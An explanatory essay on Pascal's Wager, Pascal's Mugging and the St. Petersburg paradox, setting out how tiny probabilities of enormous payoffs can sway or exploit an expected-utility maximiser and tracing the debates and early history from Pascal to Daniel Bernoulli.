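# Pascal's Wager, Pascal's Mugging and the St. Petersburg paradox: how tiny chances of huge payoffs can exploit an expected-utility maximiser

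## How expected utility values a gamble, and what it means to exploit it

Expected utility theory is the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. For each option, the agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results, then chooses the option with the highest total. This rule gives sensible answers for everyday bets, but it can give questionable ones when an option carries a very small chance of a very large payoff, because a large enough payoff can make up for almost any low probability.

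Three problems made this trouble famous. Pascal's Wager, from notes that the French mathematician Blaise Pascal wrote in the 1650s, is an argument for believing in God based on an infinite reward. The St. Petersburg paradox, which the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli raised in a letter of 1713, concerns a coin game for which no finite price seems too high. In *Pascal's Mugging*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) imagined a stranger who demands five dollars and makes a threat so enormous that, by the victim's own calculation, paying is the better choice.

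### Putting a number on a gamble

A prospect, or gamble, is a set of possible outcomes, each with a probability. Sometimes the probabilities come from a known device such as a fair coin. More often they are the agent's own credences, a credence being the probability, from 0 to 1, that an agent personally gives to a claim. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome. If a prospect has outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, its expected utility is

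EU = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

where u(x) stands for the utility of x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* works through a simple case. It costs $1 to play a game in which a fair coin pays $3 on heads and nothing on tails, so the player ends up either $2 ahead or $1 behind. For someone who values every dollar equally, the expected utility of playing is (½ × 2) + (½ × −1) = ½. Staying out is worth 0, so this person should play. Cut the prize to $2 and the sum comes to exactly 0, at which point either choice is fine.

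Few people value every dollar equally, so the theory uses utility instead of money. If someone's utility is the square root of their total wealth and they own $1, refusing the $3 game leaves them with a utility of 1. Playing gives an even chance of √3 or 0, which averages about 0.87, so they should refuse. If they had $100, they should play, because playing averages about 10.02 and refusing gives 10. A utility curve that flattens like this as wealth grows is the theory's usual explanation of why people avoid risk.

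John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in 1944 that if an agent's preferences among gambles obey a few axioms, the agent in effect maximises the expected value of some utility function. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) explains that the preferences determine this function except for its zero point and unit, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit are two scales for one temperature. The continuity axiom, which is important for what follows, requires that if B lies between A and C in preference, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

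### Infinite payoffs, unbounded utility and infinite expectations

Discussions of tiny chances and huge payoffs easily run together three ideas that involve infinity in different ways.

An outcome has infinite utility if the agent values it above every finite amount, as with salvation in the Wager. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so one chance in a trillion of heaven has the same expected utility as an even chance. The standard theory excludes such outcomes because its utilities are real numbers, and infinity is not a real number. Infinite utility also violates the theory's continuity axiom, which requires some gamble between $1 and heaven to be exactly as good as $2. No such gamble exists, because any chance of heaven makes the gamble better than $2, and without that chance it is worth only $1.

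Utility is unbounded when every outcome has a finite value but there is no upper limit on those values. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a fictional Pascal with this kind of utility, who values two happy days twice as much as one and 2,000 twice as much as 1,000. Each extra day adds as much value as the one before, though any finite number of days has only finite value.

A gamble can have infinite expected utility even though every payoff is finite. In the St. Petersburg game, each prize is twice as large and half as likely as the one before, without end, so every prize adds the same amount to the expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* stresses that the player always wins a finite amount, and has a three-in-four chance of winning no more than $4. The expected utility is infinite only if utility is unbounded and there are infinitely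 many possible outcomes. Even with unbounded utility, a gamble with finitely many outcomes, each of finite utility, has a finite expected utility, because a finite sum of finite numbers is finite.

Russell and Isaacs (2020) show in *Infinite Prospects* that a ticket for the St. Petersburg game is worth more than any finite prize but less than any infinite one, so no single outcome has exactly its value. Their character Lin values money linearly and always prefers an option that is sure to turn out at least as well as another and might turn out better. A version of the game that stops after n flips is worth n dollars to Lin, and the full game is better than every such version, so the ticket is worth more than any finite sum. But the ticket is certain to pay a finite amount, so if Lin already owned something worth more than every finite sum, it would be foolish to swap it for the ticket.

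The ticket is like heaven in one respect, though, because even a one-in-a-billion chance of playing the St. Petersburg game has infinite expected utility. The philosopher Alan Hájek and the psychologist Michael Smithson call the paradox contagious for this reason.

| Problem | Payoff | Probability | Expected utility | What the agent's values must allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal's Wager | One infinite payoff | Any positive number | Infinite | An outcome of infinite utility |
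| St. Petersburg game | Endlessly many finite payoffs: 2, 4, 8, … | ½, ¼, ⅛, … | Infinite | Unbounded utility |
| Pascal's Mugging | One vast finite payoff | Tiny | Finite, but higher than the price | Utility with no ceiling, or a very high one |

Expected utility theory gives such gambles unlimited value only if utility is infinite or unbounded, the condition listed in the last column. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call a view reckless if, for any sure good and any positive probability, some finite payoff at that probability is better. An expected-utility maximiser is reckless if and only if its utility is unbounded. Suppose the sure good is worth 10 and the probability is one in a million. If utility has no ceiling, some payoff is worth more than 10 million, so a one-in-a-million chance of it is worth more than 10. If instead nothing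 can be worth more than 1 million, a one-in-a-billion chance of any payoff is worth at most 0.001, so the sure good is better.

Whether a ceiling on utility leads Pascal to refuse a particular offer depends on how high the ceiling is. In Bostrom's story, Pascal gives up a wallet worth one happy day, or 1 "util", for what he believes is a one-in-10-quadrillion chance of 1,000 quadrillion more happy days. If his utility levelled off at 100 quadrillion, the offer would still be worth 10 utils and he should accept. If it levelled off at 1 quadrillion, the offer would be worth a tenth of a util and he should refuse. A ceiling therefore still allows some strange-looking bargains, but it guarantees that, below some probability, the mugger can't succeed by promising a larger payoff.

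Even if utility has no upper bound, the mugger doesn't automatically succeed. Recklessness concerns a payoff that grows while its probability stays fixed, but an agent might believe a promise less as the promised payoff grows. If credence falls fast enough, the product of credence and payoff stays small. Yudkowsky's worry was that, on one well-known way of assigning probabilities, credence falls far more slowly than the promised payoff can grow.

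Threats work the same way with the signs reversed, and they require a utility function with no floor. Beckstead and Thomas find a floor even harder to believe in than a ceiling. Someone might grow indifferent to more years of happiness, but further years of a bad life do not seem to become any less bad.

### Three senses of "exploit"

People who worry that a tiny chance of a huge payoff can exploit an expected-utility maximiser may mean any of three problems, and proving that one exists does not prove that the others do.

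In the plainest sense, exploiting an expected-utility maximiser means talking it into a single deal that looks absurd. Bostrom's mugger has no weapon, admits this, and still gets Pascal's wallet. By Pascal's own figures, handing it over has an expected surplus of nearly 100 utils. Those figures already account for the fact that he will almost certainly never receive the happy days the mugger promises, and his preferences are consistent. To show that Pascal has made a mistake, a critic must either dispute his credence in the mugger's promise or argue on grounds other than expected utility that the deal is bad.

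For many people that ground is the conviction that nobody should hand over the wallet. This conviction is strong, but Beckstead and Thomas give reasons to be cautious about it. Nobody has a good grasp of payoffs on this scale. In real life, a person who heard such an offer would also rightly suspect a trick or a hallucination, and that suspicion may affect how people judge even an imaginary case in which the probabilities are given.

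A different charge is that the agent will accept a series of bets or trades that together bring a certain or predictable loss. This charge does not depend on intuitions about enormous numbers. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 that it will rain tomorrow and credence 0.6 that it will not. The agent's credences make 60 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays $1 if it rains, and also for a ticket that pays $1 if it stays dry. If the agent buys both, it spends $1.20 and collects $1 whatever the weather.

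A money pump does the same thing with trades. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, describes an academic in 1955 with three possible contracts: full professor at $5,000, associate professor at $5,500 and assistant professor at $6,000. The academic prefers the full professorship to the associate post and the associate post to the assistant one, but prefers the assistant post to the full professorship because it pays much more. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each exchange. After three exchanges, the academic holds the original contract and is $60 poorer.

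Philosophers disagree about what such a loss proves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* points out that the loss is sure only if the agent places the bets. The agent could refuse them, never meet a clever bookmaker, or meet a confused one who took the other side of every bet and handed over a sure gain. The argument must therefore be that being vulnerable to the loss reveals a defect in the agent's beliefs or preferences, even if the agent never loses any money. Gustafsson adds that, for the test to be fair, the agent must know the whole set-up in advance, because losing to somebody who knows more need not be irrational. The dean's scheme fails this test as it stands, because an academic who knew about all three offers in advance would stop partway. Gustafsson has to build more elaborate schemes to exploit people who look ahead.

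Neither of the victims described so far is an expected-utility maximiser. The gambler's credences break the laws of probability, and the other victim's preferences run in a circle, so no utility function can represent them. Gustafsson argues that agents who follow expected utility theory and use foresight avoid exploitation even when the offers never end. But the version of the theory Gustafsson defends covers only prospects with finitely many outcomes, so it doesn't cover the St. Petersburg game, which has infinitely many.

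Lin owns one St. Petersburg ticket, and a stranger offers an equally good one plus $100 in exchange. Lin spends $50 travelling to make the swap and learns on arrival what the stranger's ticket has won. The amount is always finite, so Lin now prefers to keep the original ticket and goes home $50 worse off. Lin could have predicted this before leaving, but Russell and Isaacs also give a variant that exploits an agent who does predict it.

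Some philosophers reply that each of Lin's choices was reasonable when Lin made it, and that rationality places no demands on a series of choices over time. Russell and Isaacs answer that this reply would also defeat a familiar argument for a central principle of expected utility theory. Someone who accepts the argument in finite cases therefore has little excuse for rejecting it in infinite ones.

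In the remaining sense of "exploit", a remote possibility with enormous stakes may outweigh every ordinary consideration in the agent's deliberations, even without a manipulator or any trades. Yudkowsky raised this concern about an AI that strictly followed the expected-utility rule and had no instinct to dismiss such possibilities as absurd. Beckstead and Thomas study an extreme form they call infinity obsession, in which the agent prefers any chance of an infinite payoff, however slight, to any certain finite good. Evidence that the infinite payoff is wildly improbable would not sway such an agent unless it proved the payoff impossible. They add that it is unclear how much difference the obsession would make in ordinary life.

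Finite stakes can be more awkward here than infinite ones. If two actions each carry some chance of an infinite reward, simple arithmetic gives both infinite expected utility and cannot rank them. But if the reward is worth a finite 10³⁰ utils, and one action gives a probability of getting it that is 10⁻²⁰ higher than the other does, that difference is worth 10 billion utils, easily enough to outweigh whatever else the agent was considering. Whether a real agent is in this position depends on its credences about remote possibilities, and on whether the possibilities that favour one action cancel those that favour the other. A verdict on Bostrom's mugger or a proof about Lin's tickets would not settle that question.

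## Pascal's Wager: an infinite prize

When Pascal died in 1662, his planned defence of Christianity was still a pile of notes, which his editors published in 1670 as the *Pensées* ("Thoughts"). The Wager comes from a note headed "Infinite, nothing", which fills two sheets of paper with many erasures and afterthoughts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the note contains several arguments that run together, and only one is what philosophers now call Pascal's Wager.

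Pascal's Wager doesn't try to prove that God exists. In the *Pensées*, Pascal holds that reason can't settle the question, which he compares to the toss of a coin an infinite distance away. He argues that everyone still has to bet, because a person who declines to live as a believer has in effect bet against God. He therefore asks which bet offers the better prospects.

### From a free bet to an infinite one

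Pascal first argues, without using probabilities, that a believer gains everything if God exists and loses nothing if God does not. Wagering for God then dominates wagering against, meaning it turns out at least as well in every case and better in some.

Pascal has an imaginary critic object, "I may perhaps wager too much." A religious life takes time and means giving up pleasures, and if there is no God, the person who gave them up is worse off. Each bet then does better in one case, so neither dominates. At the end of the note Pascal denies that this is a loss, saying that believers become honest, humble and grateful and miss out only on "poisonous pleasures". If that held for everyone, betting on God would be better whether or not God exists, but many readers will think they'd miss those pleasures.

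Pascal's next argument treats God's existence as a fair coin toss on which the player stakes one life. If the prize is two lives, the bet is worth ½ × 2 = 1 life, the same as the stake. If the prize is three lives, the bet is worth 1.5 lives and refusing it would be imprudent. An eternity of happy life is worth far more than three lives. The weak point is the probability of ½, which Pascal bases only on our not knowing whether God exists. A lottery ticket also has two possible outcomes, winning and losing, but they aren't equally likely.

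The argument that made the Wager famous drops the ½. If the prize is infinite, Pascal says, any chance of winning is enough, provided the chances of losing are finite in number. In modern form, with p for the agent's credence in God and f₁, f₂ and f₃ for any finite numbers:

| | God exists (p) | God does not exist (1 − p) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | f₁ | p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f₁ = ∞ |
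| Wager against God | f₂ | f₃ | p × f₂ + (1 − p) × f₃, a finite number |

Some readers replace f₂ with minus infinity to represent hell. Hájek and Jackson, in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, keep f₂ finite because Pascal writes that God's justice to the outcast is "less vast" than mercy towards the elect.

To see why the size of p stops mattering, replace ∞ with a finite prize V. Wagering for God is then the better bet only if

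V > f₂ + ((1 − p)/p) × (f₃ − f₁)

where f₃ − f₁ is what the believer gives up if there is no God. Say that this cost is 100 utils and f₂ is 0. At p = ½ the prize must exceed 100 utils, and at one in a million it must exceed 99,999,900. Against any fixed finite prize, a sceptic can escape by doubting more. Against an infinite prize no amount of doubt helps, so long as p stays above zero.

Pascal, writing at the very beginnings of probability theory, also defended the method of calculation against the objection that the believer gives up something certain for something merely possible. He replied that every gambler does this, and that the stake should be to the possible gain as the chance of winning is to the chance of losing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* put this rule into algebra. For a prize W with probability q, a stake s is fair when s/(W − s) = q/(1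 − q), which simplifies to s = qW, the expected value of the gamble.

The argument has three premises:

1. The table gives the right possibilities and payoffs.
2. Rationality requires a positive credence in God, and one that is not infinitely small.
3. Rationality requires maximising expected utility.

Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion may not follow, since tossing a coin to decide whether to wager for God also has infinite expected utility.

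Pascal knew that people can't believe at will. He advises unbelievers who accept his argument to act like believers, taking holy water and having masses said, until belief follows. Wagering for God thus means starting a religious way of life, which a person can choose to do. Pascal admits that this practice will "deaden your acuteness".

### How small can the credence be?

The Wager gives no reason to bet on God to someone whose credence in God is exactly 0. By the usual convention 0 × ∞ = 0, so the two bets are worth f₁ and f₃, and the argument doesn't show that f₁ is larger. Some atheists think this credence is justified because they find the idea of an all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good being contradictory. Hájek and Jackson reply that such certainty looks dogmatic. Even if God's existence is impossible, people may lack the grounds to be sure of it, just as someone without a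 proof shouldn't be certain about a mathematical conjecture.

Someone can have a credence of 0 in something without being certain that it is false, though. A radium atom might decay at exactly noon, yet standard probability theory gives that instant probability 0, because the atom could decay at any of a continuous infinity of instants. Hájek and Jackson allow that someone might similarly think God's existence is possible but has probability 0, though they add that the evidence may not warrant this view.

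Another escape is an infinitesimal credence, greater than 0 but smaller than every ordinary positive number. It might suit someone who can imagine infinitely many gods and sees no reason to favour any of them. If p is 1/∞ and ordinary arithmetic applies, then p × ∞ is 1 and wagering for God is worth about 1 + f₁, which need not exceed f₃. *Infinity in Pascal's Wager* (Oppy 2018) instead leaves the product undefined, so the agent has no expected utility to maximise. The philosopher Jeff Jordan objects in *Pascal's wager revisited* (1998) that it is unclear how anyone could measure such a credence. That is a fair worry about human beings, but a defender of the Wager cannot easily rely on it because, as Oppy says, it is hard to see why infinite utilities should make sense if infinitesimal credences do not.

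Few people could put an exact number on the probability that God exists. A range, perhaps 0 to 10 per cent, might describe their belief better, and Hájek argued in 2000 that the Wager fails if the range includes 0. At 0, the infinite prize adds nothing to the expected utility of believing, but at any higher probability it outweighs everything else, so the range as a whole doesn't settle whether to believe. Susanna Rinard replied in 2018 that if God might or might not have existed, rationality forbids a range that includes 0. But most philosophers of religion think that God either exists necessarily or could not exist at all, so on their view Rinard's condition isn't met.

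Pascal's remark that "reason can decide nothing here" suggests a more drastic option: assigning no probability to God's existence, not even zero. The expected-utility calculation would then have no probability to multiply by the infinite reward. The dominance argument would still be available, but it would still face the problem that a religious life involves sacrifices.

### Can salvation be worth infinitely much?

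Jordan explains the infinite value of heaven as an endless series of equally happy moments. Critics answer that a finite human might be able to appreciate even an endless reward only to a finite degree.

*Nonstandard numbers for qualitative decision making* gives a secular example. A patient will die within weeks without surgery. The surgery will bring either a long and happy life or immediate death, and the patient prefers it whatever the odds. Giving the long life infinite utility would explain this preference, but probably few patients have it. Someone who would accept surgery with a one in ten chance of success might well choose the remaining weeks if the chance were one in a trillion.

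Jordan's main objection is that the infinite payoffs in the table undermine the usual reason for maximising expected utility, which is that the rule follows from certain axioms. Infinite utilities break some of these axioms, including continuity. They also conflict with the principle that a higher chance of the better prize is preferable, because every nonzero chance of heaven has the same infinite expected value. A Pascalian who gives up the axioms needs another reason to maximise expected utility, and long-run averages don't provide one, since nobody makes this bet many times. Hájek has argued that rational preferences needn't satisfy continuity, but this defends infinite utility without giving a reason to maximise expected utility.

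Jordan advises making the prize enormous but finite. This version would still persuade agnostics and the less confident atheists, though Jordan gives up on at least the most confident third. Hájek and Jackson describe a finite version that would persuade more people. The Wager's human audience is finite, so someone has the smallest positive credence in God. A prize big enough to persuade that person will also persuade everyone else with a positive credence. But the arguer doesn't get to choose heaven's value. If the arguer can raise the number whenever a listener turns out to be more sceptical, the listener has good reason to ask where it comes from.

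### Rival gods

The best-known objection is that the table's "God does not exist" column covers every possibility except Pascal's God, including other gods who offer infinite rewards on other terms. The philosopher Denis Diderot remarked in 1746 that an imam could reason the same way.

Duncan's *The Many Gods Objection to Pascal's Wager* builds up the objection in stages. If one possible god saves only Christians and another saves only Muslims, both religions have infinite expected utility. Pascal can then no longer recommend Christianity in particular, but unbelief still has only finite expected utility, so unbelievers are still making a mistake. Adding a third possible god, who saves everyone, gives unbelief infinite expected utility too. A believer can reply that unbelief is still the riskier bet, because it wins in only one of the three cases and each religion wins in two.

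Unbelievers do better by pointing to a god who saves only doubters:

| | God who saves Christians | God who saves Muslims | God who saves doubters | No god |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christianity | ∞ | finite | finite | finite |
| Islam | finite | ∞ | finite | finite |
| Neither | finite | finite | ∞ | finite |

Unbelievers need only give this god some positive credence, however slight, for Pascal's own arithmetic to assign infinite expected utility to whatever it rewards. The reward doesn't have to come from a god, either. Gregory Mougin and Elliott Sober imagined an undiscovered law of nature that gives atheists eternal pleasure after death and theists eternal pain. Jackson and Rogers, in *Salvaging Pascal's Wager*, show that if infinite punishments are also possible, every option has a chance of infinite gain and of infinite loss, so its expected utility is ∞ − ∞, which is undefined.

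Gods of this kind are easy to invent. James Cargile proposed one for each real number, who likes contemplating that number above all else. Richard Gale proposed one who saves all and only those believers who step on exactly one pavement crack in their lives, another who requires two cracks, and so on. Rival gods damage the Wager only if they offer infinite rewards on conflicting conditions. If every god rewarded the same general piety, it wouldn't matter which one a person chose.

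### Choosing among the gods

A defender of the Wager can say that some bets with infinite expected utility are better than others. Duncan imagines an urn of a million balls, one white and the rest black. A "safe bet" ticket wins if the ball drawn is black, and a "long shot" ticket wins if it is white. Everyone would take the safe bet if the prize were a million dollars, and raising the prize to infinite happiness seems no reason to become indifferent. George Schlesinger proposed that when several options have infinite expected utility, the agent should pick the one most likely to deliver the prize. Under this rule, the mere possibility of a god who rewards doubt would not justify doubt. The doubter would have to think this god at least as probable as the others.

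Jackson and Rogers work out a version in which the size of the reward counts as well. Their invented agent, Peter, has these credences:

- 0.5 in atheism, and 0.2 in universalism, on which everyone reaches heaven
- 0.1 each in a Platonic afterlife of 10,000 years and a Buddhist one of 100 trillion
- 0.03 each in Mormonism, Hinduism and Islam
- 0.01 in Christianity

Jackson and Rogers deliberately describe the religions crudely. A year in any heaven is worth 10 units of utility, and a year of punishment is worth −10 under Mormonism and Hinduism and −20 under Islam and Christianity. They add up each option's expected utility over longer and longer periods and see which total stays highest, instead of multiplying by infinity.

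Atheism has the highest expected utility for the first hundred years, and the Platonic and Buddhist views tie for the highest at 10,000 years. Over a long enough period, only the endless afterlives matter, and universalism doesn't affect the choice because it rewards Peter whatever he believes. Believing in Islam gains him 0.03 × (10 + 20) = 0.9 units a year more than atheism, while Mormonism or Hinduism gains him 0.6 and Christianity 0.3. Peter should therefore choose Islam, even though he thinks it is 97 per cent likely to be false.

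This answers the charge that infinite stakes make all religions equal, but it gives up the remarkable feature of Pascal's argument, its ability to support belief in God without help from the evidence. If Peter's credence in Christianity had been 0.04, with his credence in atheism slightly lower, he should have become a Christian. Chen and Rubio, in *Surreal Decisions* (2020), reach a similar result with a richer system of infinite numbers. When there are many possible gods, the correct bet depends crucially on the agent's credences.

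Other defenders try to shorten the list of gods. Jordan would give credence 0 to a "cooked-up" theology that has nothing in its favour beyond bare logical possibility. But an agent that gives credence 0 to something possible should be willing to give away a ticket that pays out if that thing happens, which is a bet it can lose but can't win. Jordan accepts this drawback and thinks only a nearly omniscient bookmaker could exploit it.

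Jackson and Rogers add that nobody lists every conceivable possibility before making a decision. In everyday decisions, the neglected possibilities are usually too unlikely to change the answer, but with infinite payoffs, any one of them could change it.

Anyone who limits the wager to a short list of religions has to justify that list. James Franklin holds that Pascal was writing for Parisians of 1660 who took only Catholicism and atheism seriously. Paul Saka objects that such readers knew about Islam, Judaism and several kinds of Protestantism. *Pascal, Pascalberg, and friends* argues that some agents may be blameless in ignoring all religions but one, and accepts that this allows for a Jewish Pascal and a Muslim Pascal as well as a Christian one. William Lycan and Schlesinger looked for a less personal standard and favoured a perfect God as the simplest hypothesis. Armour-Garb (1999),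 in *Betting on God*, argues that simplicity won't settle the choice.

Paul Bartha's defence is more unusual, because it lets the payoffs change the credences. For example, an agent might give credence ½ to a jealous god, who saves only its own followers, and ½ to a kind one, who saves everyone. Salvation scores 1 and anything else scores 0. Following the jealous god scores 1, since both gods would save the agent, and following the kind god scores ½. Bartha's rule multiplies the credence in each god by the score for following that god, divided by the average score, initially ¾. Credence in the jealous god rises to ⅔, then to 6/7, and approaches 1 as the rule is repeated.

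Oppy replies that a group of gods who reward one another's followers can do as well as a single jealous god. He also proposes a god who refuses to reward anyone who acts on a Pascalian calculation, perhaps out of respect for integrity. A more basic worry is that the jealous god gains credence by excluding people, even though there is no new evidence that it exists.

Duncan accepts that probabilities should decide among the gods but still thinks the Wager fails. If heaven is worth a vast finite amount H, Christianity beats unbelief only when the credence in a god who favours Christians exceeds the credence in a god who favours doubters by more than some ordinary number divided by H. That threshold is so small that practically any excess is enough. Credences of 0.00002 and 0.00001, respectively, would make Christianity overwhelmingly the better bet.

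Duncan argues that nobody can make such a fine comparison. Scripture gives some support to the god who favours Christians, but a good god who left the evidence inconclusive would be less unjust in rewarding people who respected that fact than in rewarding people who believed regardless. Readers who give scripture more weight than Duncan does will disagree about the balance, but they will have to argue from evidence about God, which Pascal hoped to make unnecessary.

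### A god with a price attached

Anyone can invent a god who wants something. Suppose a stranger tells an expected-utility maximiser that a certain god grants eternal bliss to whoever gives the stranger $100, and to nobody else. If the agent gives this claim any positive credence and bliss has infinite utility, then by Pascal's calculation it should pay. The stranger needs no evidence or track record, and could just as well ask for $1,000.

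The many-gods objection offers some protection, because the agent can think of another god who saves only those who refuse the wager. But simple arithmetic can't rank two infinite bets, so the objection protects the agent only by leaving it with no way to choose between them.

Schlesinger's rule restores both the advice and the danger. The stranger now only has to make the god who wants payment slightly more credible than the god who forbids it. The stranger's word might be enough, since nobody is vouching for the other god. The agent could answer that a god who raises money through strangers is less plausible than one who dislikes gullibility. Either way, whether the agent hands over $100 depends on which of two tiny credences is larger, and Duncan thinks people can't make that kind of comparison.

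If the size of the reward counts, the inventor can also promise a bigger one. Jackson and Rogers notice that a "super-worldview" could beat every other religion by offering the most pleasure, however little credence it has. They try to prevent this by assuming that a finite being can't enjoy infinite pleasure in a single moment. But unless there is also a highest finite amount, the next prophet can always promise ten times more. Threats work too. In Peter's case, Islam beat two equally credible religions only because its hell was twice as bad.

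Hájek raised the same worry about giving heaven a large finite value: rival sects could outbid one another forever. Duncan replies that the number represents heaven's incomparable goodness rather than measuring it, so a sect gains nothing by naming a bigger one. An agent that accepts this can ignore the bidding, but it must still decide which sect is most credible, and a very small difference in credibility will determine how it spends its life.

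## The St. Petersburg game and its first answers, 1713 to 1777

Unlike Pascal's Wager, the St. Petersburg game has an infinite expected value even though every prize is an ordinary sum of money.

On 9 September 1713, Nicolaus Bernoulli sent five problems from Basel to Pierre Rémond de Montmort, who had written a book on games of chance. Their exchange appears in English in Bernoulli and Montmort's *Correspondence of Nicolas Bernoulli concerning the St. Petersburg Game* (2013). In the fourth problem, A rolls a die until a six comes up and pays B one coin if that happens on the first roll, two coins on the second, three on the third, and so on. The fifth problem is the same game with payments that grow faster, such as 1, 2, 4, 8. Nicolaus asked what each game was worth to B and promised that Montmort would find "something most curious". Montmort replied that these problems were not difficult,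 but he did not work them out.

Nicolaus did so himself in February 1714. Let x be the value of the fourth game. One time in six, B wins a single coin at once. Otherwise, B faces the same game with every payment one coin higher, which is worth x + 1. So x = (1 + 5(x + 1))/6, which gives x = 6.

In the fifth game, if B misses the six, every later payment doubles, so the rest of the game is worth 2x. The equation becomes x = (1 + 10x)/6, which gives x = −¼. The value can't be negative, because B can't lose money. The mistake is to assume that the game has a finite value. With each further roll, the payment doubles and its probability falls by only a sixth, so each term in the sum is 5/3 times the last and the total grows without limit.

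Nicolaus concluded that multiplying payments by probabilities doesn't always give a fair price. Montmort could not believe that B's advantage was infinite, but he would not give up the rule. He promised to write down his thoughts, but in 1716 he excused himself as "absent-minded and lazy". He died in 1719.

The version with a coin comes from Gabriel Cramér, a young mathematician from Geneva, who wrote to Nicolaus from London in 1728. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads, and the player receives 1 coin if heads comes on the first toss, 2 if on the second, 4 if on the third, and so on. Cramér noted that the calculation gives an infinite price, though nobody with good sense would pay 20 coins. The game is named after the journal of the academy in St. Petersburg, where Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published an answer in 1738. *Moral Impossibility in the Petersburg Paradox* (Neugebauer,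 2010) traces the name back as far as the French mathematician Jean le Rond d'Alembert, who used it in 1768.

### An infinite average made of small winnings

Modern accounts usually double Cramér's prizes, so that a player whose first heads comes on toss n wins $2ⁿ. The probability of this is 1/2ⁿ, and the expected payoff is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

Each possible prize adds $1 to the game's expected value, and there is no last prize, so the sum of enough terms will exceed any price the seller names. With Cramér's original prizes, each term is ½ instead of 1, but the sum is still infinite.

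Yet three games in four pay at most $4. The chance of winning $32 or more is one in 16, and the chance of winning more than $1 million is about one in 524,000. Someone who pays $1,000 to play loses money in 511 games out of 512.

The French naturalist Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon tested the game by having a child toss the coin for 2,048 games. He described the results in an essay of 1777, which Hey, Neugebauer and Pasca (2010) translated in *Georges-Louis Leclerc de Buffon's 'Essays on Moral Arithmetic'*. With Cramér's prizes in écus, the games paid a total of 10,057 écus, or about 4.9 each. More than half of them paid a single écu, and the largest prize, 256 écus, came up six times.

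Buffon took this as evidence that the game was worth about 5 écus, but by his own reasoning the average rises with the number of games. In 2,048 games one would expect about 1,024 prizes of 1 écu, 512 of 2 écus, 256 of 4 and so on, which averages about 5½ écus a game. Each doubling of the number of games makes the next larger prize likely to occur and raises the average by half an écu, so after about a million games it would be near 10. Buffon replied that nobody could play that many, since it would take more than 13 years at six hours a day. That is true of a single player, but a casino with enough customers could play a million games much sooner.

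### Cramér's two ways of valuing money

Cramér blamed the infinite price on the habit of valuing money by its quantity. He thought sensible people value it by the use they can make of it. The enormous prize for a win on the hundredth toss would give him no more pleasure than 10 or 20 million coins.

To make the calculation easier, he set the limit at 2²⁴ coins, or 16,777,216. The first 24 possible prizes still add half a coin each, for a total of 12. Every later prize counts as 2²⁴ coins while its probability keeps halving, so these prizes add ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + …, which comes to 1. The game is therefore worth 13 coins.

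The exact height of the ceiling matters little. Doubling it adds only half a coin to the price, and making it 1,024 times higher raises the price from 13 coins to 18. The assumption that extra money becomes worthless above the ceiling is harder to accept, and Cramér didn't quite believe it himself. He admitted that 100 million coins would please him more than 10 million, though not ten times as much.

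In a postscript he therefore tried a utility function that never stops rising, the square root of the prize. On this scale, 40 million coins give twice the pleasure of 10 million. The expected utility of the game is

½√1 + ¼√2 + ⅛√4 + … = 1/(2 − √2) ≈ 1.71

This is an amount of utility, which Cramér converted back into money. A guaranteed payment of 1.71² coins has a utility of 1.71, so the game is worth about 2.9 coins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mistakenly gives 2.9 as the expected utility.

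Cramer found two finite prices, the second low enough to match what he thought people would pay. But he did not account for how much money the player already owned.

### Daniel Bernoulli's logarithm

Daniel Bernoulli's 1738 paper starts from that omission. In its English translation, *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (Bernoulli 1954), a very poor man finds a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. Daniel thinks this man would be wise to sell it for 9,000 ducats, and that a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. The ticket is the same for both men, so the difference must lie in how useful the money is to each.

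Daniel Bernoulli proposed that the utility of a small gain is inversely proportional to a person's wealth. If w is wealth, u is utility and b is a constant, then du = b × dw/w, and adding up these small gains makes utility a logarithmic function of wealth. Going from 100 ducats to 200 therefore adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. Each additional coin adds some utility, but less than the one before, which economists now call diminishing marginal utility. Cramér's square root has the same property, as Daniel acknowledged when he learned of the earlier letter and printed part of it in his paper.

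The simplest calculation ignores existing wealth and takes the utility of a prize to be its natural logarithm. With prizes of $2ⁿ, the expected utility is

½ ln 2 + ¼ ln 4 + ⅛ ln 8 + … = (½ + 2/4 + 3/8 + …) × ln 2 = 2 ln 2

Since 2 ln 2 equals ln 4, the game is worth as much as a certain $4. Each prize is double the last, but its logarithm is only ln 2 larger and its probability is half as large, so the expected logarithm is finite.

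Daniel used Cramér's smaller prizes and included the player's fortune. If V is the value of the game to someone who owns w ducats, it satisfies

ln(w + V) = ½ ln(w + 1) + ¼ ln(w + 2) + ⅛ ln(w + 4) + …

V is exactly 2 ducats for someone who owns nothing, about 3 for someone with 10 ducats, about 4 for someone with 100 and about 6 for someone with 1,000. After that, each doubling of the fortune adds about half a ducat, so 20 ducats would be a reasonable price only for a player with well over 200 billion.

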